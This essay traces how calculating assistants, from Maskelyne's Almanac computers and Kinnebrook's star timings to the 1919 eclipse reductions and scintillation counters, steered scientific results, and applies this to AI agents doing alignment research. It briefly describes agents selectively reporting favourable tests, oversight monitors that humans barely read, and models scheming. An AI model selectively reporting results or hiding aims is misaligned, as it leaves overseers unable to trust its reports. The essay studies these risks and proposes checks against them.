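# How calculating assistants have steered scientific conclusions, and what that implies for automated alignment research

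## What is decided when a calculation is delegated

Scientists have seldom done all of their own arithmetic. Observatories, laboratories and statistical offices have long paid people to measure, count, calculate and tabulate. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a "computer" was usually a person who calculated for a living, generally from written instructions. Technicians read the instruments, and later, hired statisticians ran the tests. The scientist who led the project published the conclusion and answered for it, often without having seen most of the steps that led to it.

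In delegated derivation, a lead researcher has someone or something else, the assistant, carry out the steps from the raw record to the reported result. The assistant can now be an AI agent, a language model that uses tools in a loop, writing code, running it, reading the output and choosing its next step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent partly as working "with little to no human oversight". In *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), a survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, 20% of the 1,260 respondents had adopted agents that write and run analysis code by themselves.

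Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Much of it consists of ordinary experiments, in which researchers train a model in a new way, measure how often it deceives or flatters people, and compare it with the old version. By 2026, AI agents were doing this work too. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes agents at Anthropic that propose methods, run experiments and analyse the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) also had agents write a short paper on each method.

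*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This figure covers all of the company's AI research, not just alignment. Automated monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about fifty of them. Those readers are looking for harmful conduct, not questionable choices of statistics.

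*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people are still pivotal to the work, particularly in coming up with ideas. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer two open research questions. The agents managed all the engineering and wrote full papers, but the researchers who had already studied those questions flatly rejected them. One complaint was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. Plans for the field still assume more delegation. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sketches a programme in which each generation of agents helps to align the next, and humans hand over a larger share of the research each time. The final product would be a probability, reached through a very long derivation, that the new model is not scheming (hiding aims its developers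 would reject).

The two questions are how assistants have changed what scientists reported, and which checks and records would reveal those changes to a lead researcher.

### From photographic plate to verdict

The solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 is a good example because the astronomers published so many of their intermediate numbers. Two British expeditions photographed stars close to the eclipsed Sun to measure how far gravity bends starlight. *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) lists three possible results for a star at the Sun's edge: no shift, a shift of 0.87 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree) if light obeys Newton's law of gravitation, or 1.75 arcseconds if Einstein's general relativity is right. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, was the lead researcher for the plates from Sobral in Brazil.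 Two of his assistants at Greenwich, Charles Davidson and Herbert Furner, measured them.

The first step is recording, in which someone lines up a micrometer on a star's image on a glass plate and decides where the middle of the image is. The Sobral party had two telescopes. One, with a 4-inch lens, gave sharp images. Davidson and Furner both measured its plates, each in two positions, and found no appreciable difference between their measurements. The other telescope, the astrographic, had lost focus during the eclipse and produced smears. The measurer has to judge where the middle of a smear lies, but the sheet that reaches the lead researcher shows only a reading to a thousandth of a turn of the micrometer screw. The paper's section on the second expedition, to the island of Principe, acknowledges that nobody can put a precise limit on this kind of error.

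The next decision is which readings to exclude. One of the eight 4-inch plates showed no stars because of cloud, and leaving it out is uncontroversial. The Greenwich team measured the astrographic plates in only one coordinate, reasoning that the other would carry little weight. On Principe only two of sixteen plates gave results that counted, and the astronomers ignored a further determination as "practically worthless" because its probable error was as large as the whole Newtonian effect. They reported all of these exclusions in print. But an assistant can also drop a reading before it is entered in any table, and then the table won't show that it is missing.

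The calculation is where the 1919 case gets interesting. If a telescope magnifies slightly more on the day of the eclipse than on the night of the comparison photographs, the stars move outward from the centre of the plate, which looks a lot like starlight bending outward from the Sun. Dyson's team therefore had two unknowns: α, the deflection at a fixed distance from the Sun, and e, the change of scale. Averaged over sixteen astrographic photographs, the measurements of the brightest stars came down to one equation, in turns of the micrometer screw:

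α + 0.243e = 0.0435

The equation has two unknowns, e and α, so finding α requires a value for e. The team's measurements of the whole star field suggested e = 0.082, which gives α ≈ 0.024 and a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, close to Newton's prediction. The same plates and readings give a different result if the Sun's heat on the mirror blurred the images without changing the magnification. In that case, the only change of scale comes from known effects of the atmosphere and the Earth's motion, so e is 0.020, α is about 0.039, and the deflection is 1.52 arcseconds, much closer to Einstein's prediction.

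Anthropic says that with its coding tool, Claude Code, people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. Decisions about how to do a task can also affect a scientific conclusion. In 1919, the choice of how to reduce the plates changed the result by 0.59 arcseconds, about two thirds of the gap between the two theories. An assistant told only to "reduce the plates" would have had to pick a value of e, and could have reported one result without mentioning the other.

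Summarising removes more information, and whoever prepares the summary decides how much of the scatter other people see. The deflections from individual astrographic plates ranged from 0.00 to 1.91 arcseconds, which the mean of 0.86 does not show. Three ways of solving for the deflection with the scale left free gave 0.86, 0.93 and 0.99. The 0.93 went forward, alongside 1.98 from the 4-inch lens, with a probable error of 0.12, and 1.61 from Principe, with a probable error of 0.30.

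A verdict needs a decision rule, which turns estimates into a judgement on the hypothesis. Dyson and Eddington gave the astrographic set little weight and found for Einstein. Since 1980 critics have charged them with throwing out the data that favoured Newton, and some have blamed Arthur Eddington's enthusiasm for relativity. The physicist Daniel Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, went through the Greenwich archive and found no sign that Eddington took part in the Sobral calculations. Dyson's handwriting appears throughout them, and Dyson was a moderate sceptic who later wrote that the result was "contrary to my expectations". Kennefick suspects the team reasoned that the plates supported Newton only if the instrument's magnification had changed, so the Newtonian answer depended on a fault in the instrument. In 1979 a team at Greenwich remeasured the plates by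 machine and got 1.90 arcseconds for the 4-inch lens and 1.55 ± 0.34 for the astrographic.

Kennefick has the better of this argument, I.e. the exclusion was probably right.

The best evidence for that is a note written at three in the morning on 30 May 1919, the night after the eclipse, before anyone had measured a deflection. In it, the observers at Sobral doubted whether much could come of the astrographic plates. But Dyson decided how little those plates should count only after he had seen both Sobral results, so without the note it would be much harder to tell whether he had judged the plates on their quality or preferred the other result.

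The last step is the write-up. The paper of 1920 prints the third data set plate by plate, along with the alternative figure of 1.52, although *The 1919 eclipse results that verified general relativity and their later detractors* describes the set as "discarded as defective". The 1920 paper's general conclusions mention only 0.93, so a reader who skips to them sees a discordant number without learning that a different assumption about the telescope removes most of the discrepancy. Dyson knew about both figures, but a lead researcher whose assistant does the calculation and also drafts the paper may know only what is in the draft.

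### Steering without lying

An assistant can push a conclusion one way or another without any wish to deceive, and there are four ways for it to happen.

The simplest way an assistant can affect a result is by making an error, such as misreading a measuring screw, getting a sign wrong, or leaving a bug in the code. An error here is anything the assistant would correct on seeing it. Scattered errors partly cancel, but they can bias the conclusion when people check unevenly, for instance when a lead researcher sends back every surprising result and accepts every welcome one.

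An expectation effect is a shift in recorded or computed results toward what the assistant believes is wanted. A measurer who hopes for a large deflection may set the crosshair slightly further out on each smear, perhaps without noticing. Discretion is the room an assistant has to choose among defensible ways of handling the data, and the choice between e = 0.082 and e = 0.020 is a clear example. Selection, or selective reporting, means passing on some results and leaving out others because of how they came out. It requires several results to choose from, so it gets easier as calculations take less time and effort.

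Fraud and sabotage differ from selection by an honest assistant. A fraudulent assistant invents or alters results, or misdescribes the work, in order to be believed. A saboteur wants the research to fail or its conclusion to be false. An honest assistant will say truthfully how many analyses they ran, so asking, or keeping a log, may be enough to find out. Selection and fraud can still be hard to separate. An assistant who withholds nineteen results is selecting, but has lied if they then call the twentieth the only analysis. Intent is especially hard to establish with AI agents, and it is often more useful to ask what the agent did and what it passed on.

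Blinding, the classic defence against expectation, means keeping from the assistant any information that would reveal which result is expected. This is awkward with eclipse plates, because the Sun's corona shows which photograph is which. Blinding can also restrain discretion, though it does not prevent or correct a wrong sign. Dyson's team, for example, could have set the value of e from what they knew of the telescope before anyone worked out the deflection.

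### Twenty tests and one result

Selection misleads even when each number is correct, and explaining how takes some statistics. A test usually starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect, such as that a new training method changes nothing or that a coin is fair. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines the p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. Suppose a coin lands heads 15 times in 20 tosses. A fair coin produces a split at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 4.1% of the time, so p = 0.041. Researchers commonly call a result "statistically significant" when p is 0.05 or less, so 15 heads would qualify but 14 (p = 0.115) would not.

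The p-value measures how unusual the data would be under a list of assumptions, not the probability that the coin is fair. Greenland and colleagues stress that the list includes an assumption about conduct, namely that nobody chose to present this p-value because it was small.

Suppose a lead researcher asks an assistant whether a training method makes a model less deceptive, and the method actually makes no difference. The assistant runs twenty independent tests at the 5% level. Each has a 95% chance of correctly showing no significant effect. The chance that all twenty do so is 0.95^20, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Even with fourteen tests, a false positive is more likely than not. Real analyses of a single data set overlap, so the chance is usually lower than this, but it stays above 5% unless all the tests amount to the same one.

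If the assistant runs twenty tests and passes on only the strongest result, the lead researcher sees one test with, say, p = 0.03 and reports it in good faith, without knowing about the other nineteen. A scientist who runs all the tests alone at least knows how many there were.

Even a single test may have been chosen for its result, if the assistant looked at the data before deciding which cases to drop and which outcome to examine. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), the American Statistical Association's guidance, therefore asks researchers to disclose the number of hypotheses they explored, all their decisions about data collection, every analysis and every p-value. A lead researcher who doesn't know that an assistant ran twenty tests will keep using a threshold of 0.05. Knowing the number, the lead researcher could require p ≤ 0.0025 for each test, which is 0.05 divided by twenty,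 and so bring the chance of any false alarm back to just under 5%.

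## Archival evidence on human computers at observatories

Hand calculation was too slow for an assistant to try twenty analyses and report the best one. Eighteenth-century astronomers worried about ordinary error, and their surviving papers show fairly well how they guarded against it and how those safeguards could fail. At Harvard a century later, the assistants also had to decide which differences between stars were worth recording, and no one could judge those decisions by checking the arithmetic.

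### Two computers and a comparer

In 1765 Nevil Maskelyne, the new Astronomer Royal and head of the Greenwich Observatory, proposed a yearly book of tables that would let sailors find their longitude from the Moon. The first *Nautical Almanac*, for 1767, came out less than two years later, according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Nevil Maskelyne* (2008), and he supervised the people who calculated each edition until he died in 1811.

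The Moon moves against the stars by about half a degree an hour, so a navigator can tell the time from the angle between the Moon and a bright star. The Almanac listed these angles for every third hour of Greenwich time. Suppose it gives 40° for 9 p.m. and 41.5° for midnight, and a navigator measures 40.5° after the usual corrections. That is a third of the way between them, so it is 10 p.m. in Greenwich. If local time on the ship is 8 p.m., the ship is two hours behind Greenwich, which puts it at 30° west. According to the museum Colonial Williamsburg's account of the computer Mary Edwards, the Almanac cut the navigator's calculation from four hours to thirty minutes.

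But the sailor relied on someone else's arithmetic. An error of one arcminute (a sixtieth of a degree) in a tabulated angle shifts the ship's calculated position by half a degree of longitude, or 30 nautical miles at the equator.

Greenwich did not have the staff for this work, so Maskelyne hired computers around Britain who did it at home. Daston (2017), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, describes how he sent them "precepts", written instructions for each step, with printed forms to fill in. The computer took a month of the Moon's positions, looked up one value after another in fourteen different books of tables, and combined them as the precepts directed. A second person, the "anti-computer", worked out the same month separately. Both sets then went to a comparer, who looked for disagreements, worked out which figure was wrong and corrected it. Two computers covered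 January to June and another two covered July to December. Each computer earned a fixed amount per month of tables, which was six pounds and five shillings in 1773.

Daston calls the work of Maskelyne's computers "by no means mechanical" and contrasts it with a French project of the 1790s. The engineer Gaspard de Prony wanted new tables of logarithms and gave most of the work to seventy or eighty people who knew only elementary arithmetic. They did about a thousand additions or subtractions a day. Seven or eight people with mathematical training had already broken the formulas down into those sums, so the workers could make arithmetic mistakes but had no choices to make. Maskelyne's computers did longer and more varied work and could go wrong in more ways. But Maskelyne had still set the method, so if two of them disagreed about the Moon's place at noon on 4 March, at least one had made a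 mistake.

Independent duplication is useful here because two people rarely make the same slip in the same place. If they do the same calculation without seeing each other's work, most slips show up as disagreements. The comparer then has to redo only the few figures that differ, rather than the whole month's calculations.

In the Almanac's early years, two of the computers copied from each other. The comparer caught them, and Maskelyne dismissed both. Copying was tempting because computers were paid for each month of tables, and a month could be copied in an evening. This was fraud by the distinction drawn earlier, since they passed off one calculation as two. Presumably they wanted the money for less work and did not intend to make the Moon's positions wrong.

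If one computer copies another's work, the duplicate calculation is worse than a single one, because the comparer would at least be suspicious of unchecked figures. Suppose the first computer makes ten slips in a month. A partner working independently gets those ten figures right and makes ten slips elsewhere, so the comparer finds twenty disagreements to settle. If the partner copies, the comparer finds none, and all ten slips go to the printer as if two people had confirmed the figures. This also suggests how to catch copyists. Tired people doing long sums ought to disagree now and then, so a month without disagreements deserves a second look, and the same wrong figure on both sheets is stronger grounds for suspicion.

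Two honest computers could also make the same mistake. They followed the same precepts and used the same fourteen books, so a misprint in one book would put the same wrong number on both sheets. Mistakes that several workers share are called correlated errors, and the comparer could not detect them by comparing the sheets. The Board of Longitude, the official body that paid for the Almanac, knew that printed tables could be wrong. Its minutes for 1737 to 1779, described in Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude*, include a discussion of errors in the tables of the satellites. Finding such errors required comparing the tables with the sky, which a second computer working at home in Cornwall could not do.

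The comparer also needs to know who did the work on each sheet, and for eleven years the Almanac's accounts listed one computer under the wrong name. Maskelyne hired John Edwards, a preacher and amateur astronomer, as a computer in 1773, but according to Colonial Williamsburg, his wife Mary did nearly all the work from the start. After Edwards died in 1784, she asked to continue it in her own name.

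This did no harm, because Mary Edwards was very good. She was soon calculating a full year of tables, half the Almanac's computing load, and her daughters helped. She also taught new computers, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. Teaching can produce correlated errors, because a pupil picks up the teacher's shortcuts, and if the two later work on the same month, they may go wrong at the same step. There is no evidence that this happened, but it would have been hard to rule out with only about 35 computers in the Almanac's first 46 years, many of them working from home.

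### Eight tenths of a second

Maskelyne could pay two people to calculate the same table, but a star crosses the meridian (the north–south line through the sky) once a night, and usually one person timed it. The Greenwich telescope used for this pointed only along the meridian and had five vertical wires in its field of view. The observer listened to a clock that beat once a second and noted the star's position at the last beat before it reached a wire and at the first beat after. If the wire lay three tenths of the way between those two positions, and the earlier beat was the twelfth second, the star had crossed at 12.3 seconds. The observer repeated this at each wire and averaged the five times. *Errors of judgement at Greenwich in 1796* (Mollon and Perkins, 1996) explains that Maskelyne thought the method accurate to about a tenth of a second.

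David Kinnebrook became Maskelyne's assistant in May 1794, and at first the two men's timings agreed. According to Maskelyne's printed account, Kinnebrook began recording the stars half a second late in August 1795, and by January 1796 he was eight tenths of a second late. Maskelyne dismissed him that winter, "though with reluctance", calling him diligent and useful in other respects.

The sky turns through 15 arcseconds per second of time, so a difference of eight tenths of a second between Maskelyne's and Kinnebrook's timings amounts to 12 arcseconds. If one observer times both the Moon and the stars around it, a consistent delay cancels out, because only the interval between them counts. But if Maskelyne times the stars and Kinnebrook times the Moon, the Moon's position is off by the full 12 arcseconds. An error of that size would put a ship's calculated position off by about six nautical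 miles if it reached the Almanac in full.

Maskelyne assumed that the fault was Kinnebrook's. He supposed that his assistant had abandoned the proper procedure and fallen into "some irregular and confused method of his own". This was a reasonable guess, but he was judging Kinnebrook's timings against his own and had no third observer to compare them both with.

In 1816 the German astronomer Bernhard von Lindenau drew attention to Kinnebrook's dismissal, and Friedrich Bessel, who ran the observatory at Königsberg, then began comparing his observations with those of other practised observers. He found differences at least as large as the one that had led to the dismissal. He and one of them, Henrik Walbeck, differed by just over a second.

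Suppose a star crosses the wire at a true time t, and one observer habitually records t + a while another records t + b. Nobody knows t, so nobody can work out a or b from these records, but subtracting one record from the other gives a − b. Astronomers came to call this difference the personal equation. They could measure it by having two people time the same stars, then use it to bring one person's timings into line with the other's. The 0.8 seconds at Greenwich was a difference of this kind, so Kinnebrook may have been late, Maskelyne may have been early, or both.

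Correcting for a difference in timing between observers works only if the difference stays constant, and it often didn't. The difference between Bessel and the astronomer Wilhelm Struve grew from almost nothing in 1814 to about a second in 1823. Astronomers eventually developed recording instruments to reduce the observer's role in timing, and experimental psychologists, beginning with Wilhelm Wundt's Leipzig laboratory in 1879, studied why people differ.

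Mollon and Perkins's reanalysis of the manuscript book of timings suggests that Kinnebrook was somewhat more at fault than the usual account allows. He has become the standard example of an assistant punished for differences in perception and reaction time that he could not control.

There was no independent record of when the stars really crossed, so signs of error had to be found in the timings themselves. One sign is the last digit, the tenths of a second. Over many stars, each digit should appear about equally often, but Maskelyne and Kinnebrook both favoured certain digits. Maskelyne favoured 0, 2 and 3, more strongly in May 1794 than in 1787. In the autumn of 1794, Kinnebrook leaned heavily toward whole seconds and almost never wrote a 1. A year later he was rounding most of his entries and seldom estimated tenths.

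The other sign is uneven timing. A star drifts past the wires at a steady rate, so the four intervals between the five timings should be nearly equal, and their scatter measures the observer's consistency even when the true time is unknown. Maskelyne's scatter (median standard deviation) was 0.269 seconds in May 1794. Kinnebrook's was 0.353 seconds in October 1794 and 0.461 seconds a year later.

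Kinnebrook's rounding alone could account for much of his unevenness. Rounding to the nearest second can shift a time by up to half a second either way, so a perfect observer who rounded every reading would still produce intervals that scatter by roughly 0.4 seconds. Rounding can't account for his lateness, because it makes a reading too early about as often as too late.

The cause of the 0.8-second discrepancy is less clear. Attending to the clock rather than the star can make the beat seem to come earlier, but Mollon and Perkins estimate this effect at only 0.05 to 0.1 seconds. Switching attention from one to the other may take 0.3 seconds, which could explain part of the discrepancy if the two observers switched in opposite directions. Mollon and Perkins think neither explanation is enough. They suggest that Kinnebrook remembered the beat as closer than it was to the moment when the star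 met the wire.

Kinnebrook's frequent letters home, copies of which reached the Royal Greenwich Observatory in 1985, further complicate the story of his dismissal. He had broken a wire in the telescope and a plumb line on another instrument. He had also displeased Maskelyne by writing to the astronomer William Herschel about a comet. When he asked for time off in August 1795, Maskelyne objected that he would have to sit up until one or two in the morning to observe in Kinnebrook's place. That winter Maskelyne pressed him to marry a Mrs Wilkinson, the niece of a friend. On 10 January 1796 Kinnebrook reported that he had declined on his father's advice, and within a fortnight he had lost his job.

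Mollon and Perkins conclude that Maskelyne's stated reason for dismissing Kinnebrook was sound but may not have been the real one. That seems right, though the second half is less certain because the letters give only one side of a quarrel and the timing could be a coincidence. The rounded digits are better evidence than the gossip because Kinnebrook wrote them himself, night by night, before any dispute over them. They show that his observing was getting worse. A fixed correction of 0.8 seconds would have removed his average lateness that January but not the rest of his error. It may also be relevant that Maskelyne employed him again in 1801 as a computer for the Almanac, which required calculation but no timing of stars.

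### Maury's sharp lines

Edward Pickering, the director and lead researcher at the Harvard College Observatory, relied on assistants to sort stars into classes. This gave them an influence that is harder to check than a wrong time or angle, which someone can correct by measuring again.

Pickering's staff photographed stars through a prism, which spreads each star's light into a strip of colours called a spectrum. Dark lines cross the spectrum where gases in the star's outer layers absorb particular colours. In the 1880s, the physics that might have shown which features of these lines mattered didn't exist yet, so whoever devised a classification had to decide which features to look at.

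Antonia Maury joined the staff in 1888 and worked on bright northern stars. Her catalogue, published in 1897 with her name on the title page, sorted them into 22 groups by which spectral lines were present and how strong they were. She gave many of the stars a second label for the width and sharpness of the lines. Stars in division a had lines of ordinary width, those in b had wide, hazy lines, and those in c had unusually narrow, sharp ones. She used "ac" for stars that fell between a and c.

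Her colleague Annie Jump Cannon, who was classifying the southern stars, published a simpler scheme in 1901. It used the letters O, B, A, F, G, K and M, in that order, with numbered steps between them, and had no label for the width of the lines. Pickering adopted it. Cannon could apply it very fast, and over the following decades she classified more than 225,000 stars with it for the Henry Draper Catalogue. Astronomers elsewhere took up the same letters and still use them.

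Ejnar Hertzsprung, a Dane who had trained as a chemist, saw what had been lost. In papers of 1905 and 1907, he looked at how quickly stars drift across the sky from year to year. Nearby stars tend to drift faster than distant ones. Maury's c stars barely moved, so they were probably very far away, yet they looked bright. A star that looks as bright as another but is ten times as far away must give out a hundred times as much light. Two stars with the same letter in Cannon's scheme could therefore differ in luminosity by a factor of hundreds, and Maury's c label, which marked stars with narrow lines, identified the luminous ones.

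In a 1908 letter to Pickering, Hertzsprung compared neglecting the c label to classing whales with fish after a zoologist had discovered the difference. Pickering doubted that Harvard's photographs were good enough to judge the width of a spectral line.

Pickering's objection had some merit, but Hertzsprung had already answered it well. Poor focus, a long exposure or unsteady air can all thicken a line on a photographic plate, so a classifier who sees fine distinctions in blurry images may be imagining them. Maury, however, had sorted the spectra by how they looked, without using the stars' motions. If her c label had reflected only lucky focus, the stars carrying it should have drifted about as fast as the others, but they drifted more slowly. In 1922 the International Astronomical Union, which had adopted the Harvard letters, let astronomers put a c in front of them for stars with narrow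 lines.

Maury's case and Kinnebrook's therefore call for different remedies. A second observer could show that Kinnebrook's times differed from other people's. But a second classifier could not have shown that Cannon's scheme left something out, because two careful people using it would have agreed about nearly every star and neither would have recorded the width of the lines. Agreement between assistants is evidence that they applied the categories consistently, not that the categories were the right ones. A lead researcher who sees only the finished catalogue may not realise that there was a choice of categories.

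Pickering knew both Maury's and Cannon's schemes and chose Cannon's because it was quicker and, on his view of the plates, safer. It would be unfair to say that Cannon steered him, and a scheme too slow to cover 225,000 stars would also have had drawbacks. The distinction survived because Maury had printed her labels star by star, so Hertzsprung, a stranger in Copenhagen, could test them against something she had never considered. If she had kept them in a notebook, or if Pickering had told her at the outset to record only the group, Hertzsprung would have had to go back to the plates.

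### Leavitt's twenty-five stars

Henrietta Leavitt, another of Pickering's assistants, compared photographs of the Magellanic Clouds, two small galaxies in the southern sky, to find stars that brighten and fade. In 1908 she published a list of 1,777 of them under her own name. For a few she had worked out the period, the time from one peak of brightness to the next, and she remarked that the brighter stars had longer periods.

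By 1912 Leavitt had periods for 25 stars in the Small Magellanic Cloud. She found that the logarithm of the period rose almost linearly with brightness, by about 0.48 per magnitude. One magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness, so a star with ten times the period of another was about 2.1 magnitudes brighter, or roughly seven times as bright.

Since the stars were all in the same Cloud, they were at about the same distance, so the ones that looked brighter gave out more light. The relation was valuable because an astronomer could time the pulses of any star of this type, infer its luminosity compared with Leavitt's stars, and work out its relative distance from how bright it looked. In 1913, Hertzsprung used nearer stars of the same type to calibrate the relation so that it could give actual distances.

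The 1912 paper was a Harvard circular of a few pages, and Pickering signed it, as directors commonly did. Readers of the circular could see from its first sentence that the statement "has been prepared by Miss Leavitt", but someone who came across the result only in a list of references might well have taken it for Pickering's.

Attribution is partly a question of fairness, and Leavitt's admirers have good reason to press it, but it also affects how well anyone could examine the result. The 25 stars were a small fraction of the variables she had catalogued, and a sceptic would want to know how they came to be the ones with usable periods. The worry is that a star that fits the line is easier to accept than one that doesn't. Later astronomers confirmed the relation many times, so the worry proved groundless here. But in 1912 Leavitt was the person who could have answered it, and someone else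 had signed the paper. The Almanac's accounts likewise credited Mary Edwards's tables to her husband.

Leavitt noticed a regularity in an existing class of star and judged which stars were secure enough to show it. She did not alter any numbers. Pickering then assigned much of her later work, which was largely on measuring standard brightnesses, and others pursued the relation she had found. An assistant can thus depend on the lead researcher both for permission to publish a finding and for time to follow it up.

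### Errors nobody noticed

These stories include only errors that somebody caught. The comparer caught the copyists, and Maskelyne caught Kinnebrook because he was timing stars himself. Had both men drifted late by the same amount, their timings would have kept agreeing and there would be no Kinnebrook affair to study. The one known case of copying among some 35 computers is therefore a minimum count and shouldn't be treated as a rate.

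Some errors in the Almanac were also too small for its users to notice. On his voyage to St Helena in 1761, Maskelyne found longitude by the Moon to within a degree and a half, as Royal Museums Greenwich reports. This was far better than ordinary reckoning, which could be off by up to ten degrees. An error of a degree and a half in longitude corresponds to three arcminutes in the angle between the Moon and a star. A 12-arcsecond error in a table, the size of Kinnebrook's discrepancy, would have been hidden by the navigator's own errors. By 1793 the computers were also working ten years ahead, so an error could sit in print for a decade before any sailor needed the page.

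Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) note in *Manufacturing the Nautical Almanac* that the Almanac's accuracy later attracted satire and criticism, and that the work seems to have suffered after Maskelyne's death. These complaints are useful evidence of the errors that critics found, but historians can't use them to work out how many errors got past both computers and the comparer in a good year.

The surviving papers are themselves selective. Cambridge Digital Library warns that the Board of Longitude's minutes are neither exhaustive nor wholly accurate. They often rest on one attendee's notes, and from 1765 to 1811 those notes were often by Maskelyne, who also ran the Almanac. Clerks later recopied some of the minutes and made mistakes. George Airy, a later Astronomer Royal, collected them and had them bound in 1858, and his choices may have affected what the collection contains. Until Kinnebrook's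 letters came to light, the main account of his dismissal was by Maskelyne, who had dismissed him.

Expectation effects are even harder to find in an archive. A computer who nudged a doubtful figure toward the one he thought Maskelyne wanted would have left only the altered figure. Mollon and Perkins detected Kinnebrook's rounding because the transit book preserves the reading at each of the five wires. The rounding would have been much harder to see if Greenwich had kept only the averages.

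Whether readers can find an error in a published result depends heavily on what was printed. In his 1913 paper, Hertzsprung reported that the Small Magellanic Cloud had a parallax, the small apparent shift that astronomers use to measure distance, of 0.0001 arcseconds. That corresponds to about 33,000 light-years, but the paper gives the distance as 3,000. Because Hertzsprung printed the parallax as well as the distance, anyone who redoes the division can see that a factor of ten is missing.

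## Archival evidence on laboratory technicians and counters

Maskelyne's computers appear in the Almanac's accounts, though one is listed under her husband's name. Laboratory assistants often left fewer records, because the scientists who employed them paid them privately and published without naming them. Historians have had to reconstruct their work from prefaces, letters and complaints about accidents.

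### Boyle's assistants

Robert Boyle, one of the founders of experimental chemistry and physics, ran a crowded laboratory in seventeenth-century England. In *The Invisible Technician*, Shapin (1989) searched Boyle's writings for signs of who did the work there. According to *The invisible drones*, a Science Musings newspaper column about Shapin's article, Boyle directed and dictated while assistants built the apparatus, prepared the chemicals and performed the experiments.

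Denis Papin, a French physician, is the best-documented of them. He had worked on air pumps for Christiaan Huygens in Paris before joining Boyle in the later 1670s, when Boyle's health was poor. Boyle published their experiments in 1680 in a book under his own name. He acknowledged in the preface that Papin had designed some of the apparatus, carried out the experiments, written the account of them and drawn some of the conclusions. Papin therefore had discretion at nearly every step, from the choice of equipment to the interpretation, though a reader who skipped the preface would have attributed all of these decisions to Boyle.

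Most of Boyle's assistants got no such preface. Shapin explains this mainly by social rank. A gentleman with a private income supposedly had no reason to lie, so other gentlemen accepted his word about what had happened in an experiment. The word of a paid servant, who depended on a master, carried little weight, so naming a servant as the person who had actually watched the experiment would have weakened the report. Shapin also points to an old distinction between knowledge and skill, in a passage that the online essay *modest witnesses* quotes: "They made machines work, but they could not make knowledge."

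According to Shapin, Boyle's assistants were most visible, though still anonymous, when their lack of skill spoiled an experiment. This makes Boyle's books a poor guide to how reliable the assistants were. If an assistant broke the glass in three of a hundred trials and Boyle mentioned the assistant only in those three, readers would not learn that the same person had carried out the other ninety-seven.

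### Flashes in the dark

In the 1920s, physicists in Cambridge and Vienna disagreed for years about what their assistants could see. *The Radioactivists* (Hughes, 1993) reconstructs the dispute from both sides' letters and notebooks.

The experiments used alpha particles, which are fast helium nuclei emitted by some radioactive substances. Ernest Rutherford had reported in 1919 that an alpha particle could knock a proton, or hydrogen nucleus, out of a nitrogen atom. Physicists called this artificial disintegration and wanted to know which other elements would disintegrate. They aimed alpha particles at a sample and put a screen coated with zinc sulphide nearby. A particle that hit the screen made a faint flash, called a scintillation, and an observer in a dark room watched for these flashes through a microscope. Protons can get through more material than alpha particles that have bounced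 off the sample, so the experimenters put an absorber in front of the screen to stop the alpha particles and counted the remaining flashes.

The flashes of 1923 left no trace, so the only record of them was the number that the counter called out. Nobody could recount them later in the way that the team at Greenwich remeasured the 1919 eclipse plates in 1979.

Counting almost forced a laboratory to delegate. James Chadwick, deputy to Rutherford, who headed the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, recalled in an interview (Weiner, *James Chadwick*, 1969) that the counters sat in a dark box for about half an hour while Rutherford's technician, Crowe, set up the radioactive source. They then counted for a minute at a time, with rests, and stopped for the day before their eyes tired. In Vienna, counters took turns of twenty to thirty seconds while a recorder called the start and finish and wrote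 down the result. Both laboratories therefore needed several patient people with good eyes. Cambridge used research students and kept one of them, Herbert Hirst, as a counter after he moved to the chemistry department. In Vienna, by December 1927, three young women did all the counting for the disintegration group. Hans Pettersson, who led the group with Gerhard Kirsch, told Chadwick that men got bored with the routine and eventually saw nothing, whereas "women can go on for ever".

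Chadwick thought counters were at least as likely to see too much as too little. He told Weiner that it was very easy to imagine scintillations, and that the main purpose of his counting drill was to prevent this.

### Which atoms broke

By 1923 Rutherford and Chadwick had obtained protons from six light elements. That September, Kirsch and Pettersson, at Stefan Meyer's Institute for Radium Research in Vienna, announced protons from four more: lithium, beryllium, magnesium and silicon. Two Cambridge research students replied that the Vienna group had probably seen unusually penetrating alpha particles from its own radioactive source.

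In 1924, Rutherford and Chadwick moved their screen out of the direct line of the source and found seven more elements that gave protons. Magnesium and silicon were among them, so the Vienna group had been right about those. Of the elements from boron to potassium, the Cambridge group now excluded only carbon and oxygen. Kirsch and Pettersson promptly reported that these two also disintegrated. They came to believe that disintegration was a general property of atoms, and they found many more fragments than the Cambridge group did.

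Cambridge had itself made the mistake it accused Vienna of making. In 1920 Rutherford announced a new particle, of mass three, that alpha particles supposedly knocked out of nitrogen and oxygen. Chadwick, who had taken part in some of the experiments, told Weiner that he had seen no evidence for it. He distrusted the counts because the laboratory had no proper drill at the time. In 1924 he and Rutherford found that the flashes had come from the source.

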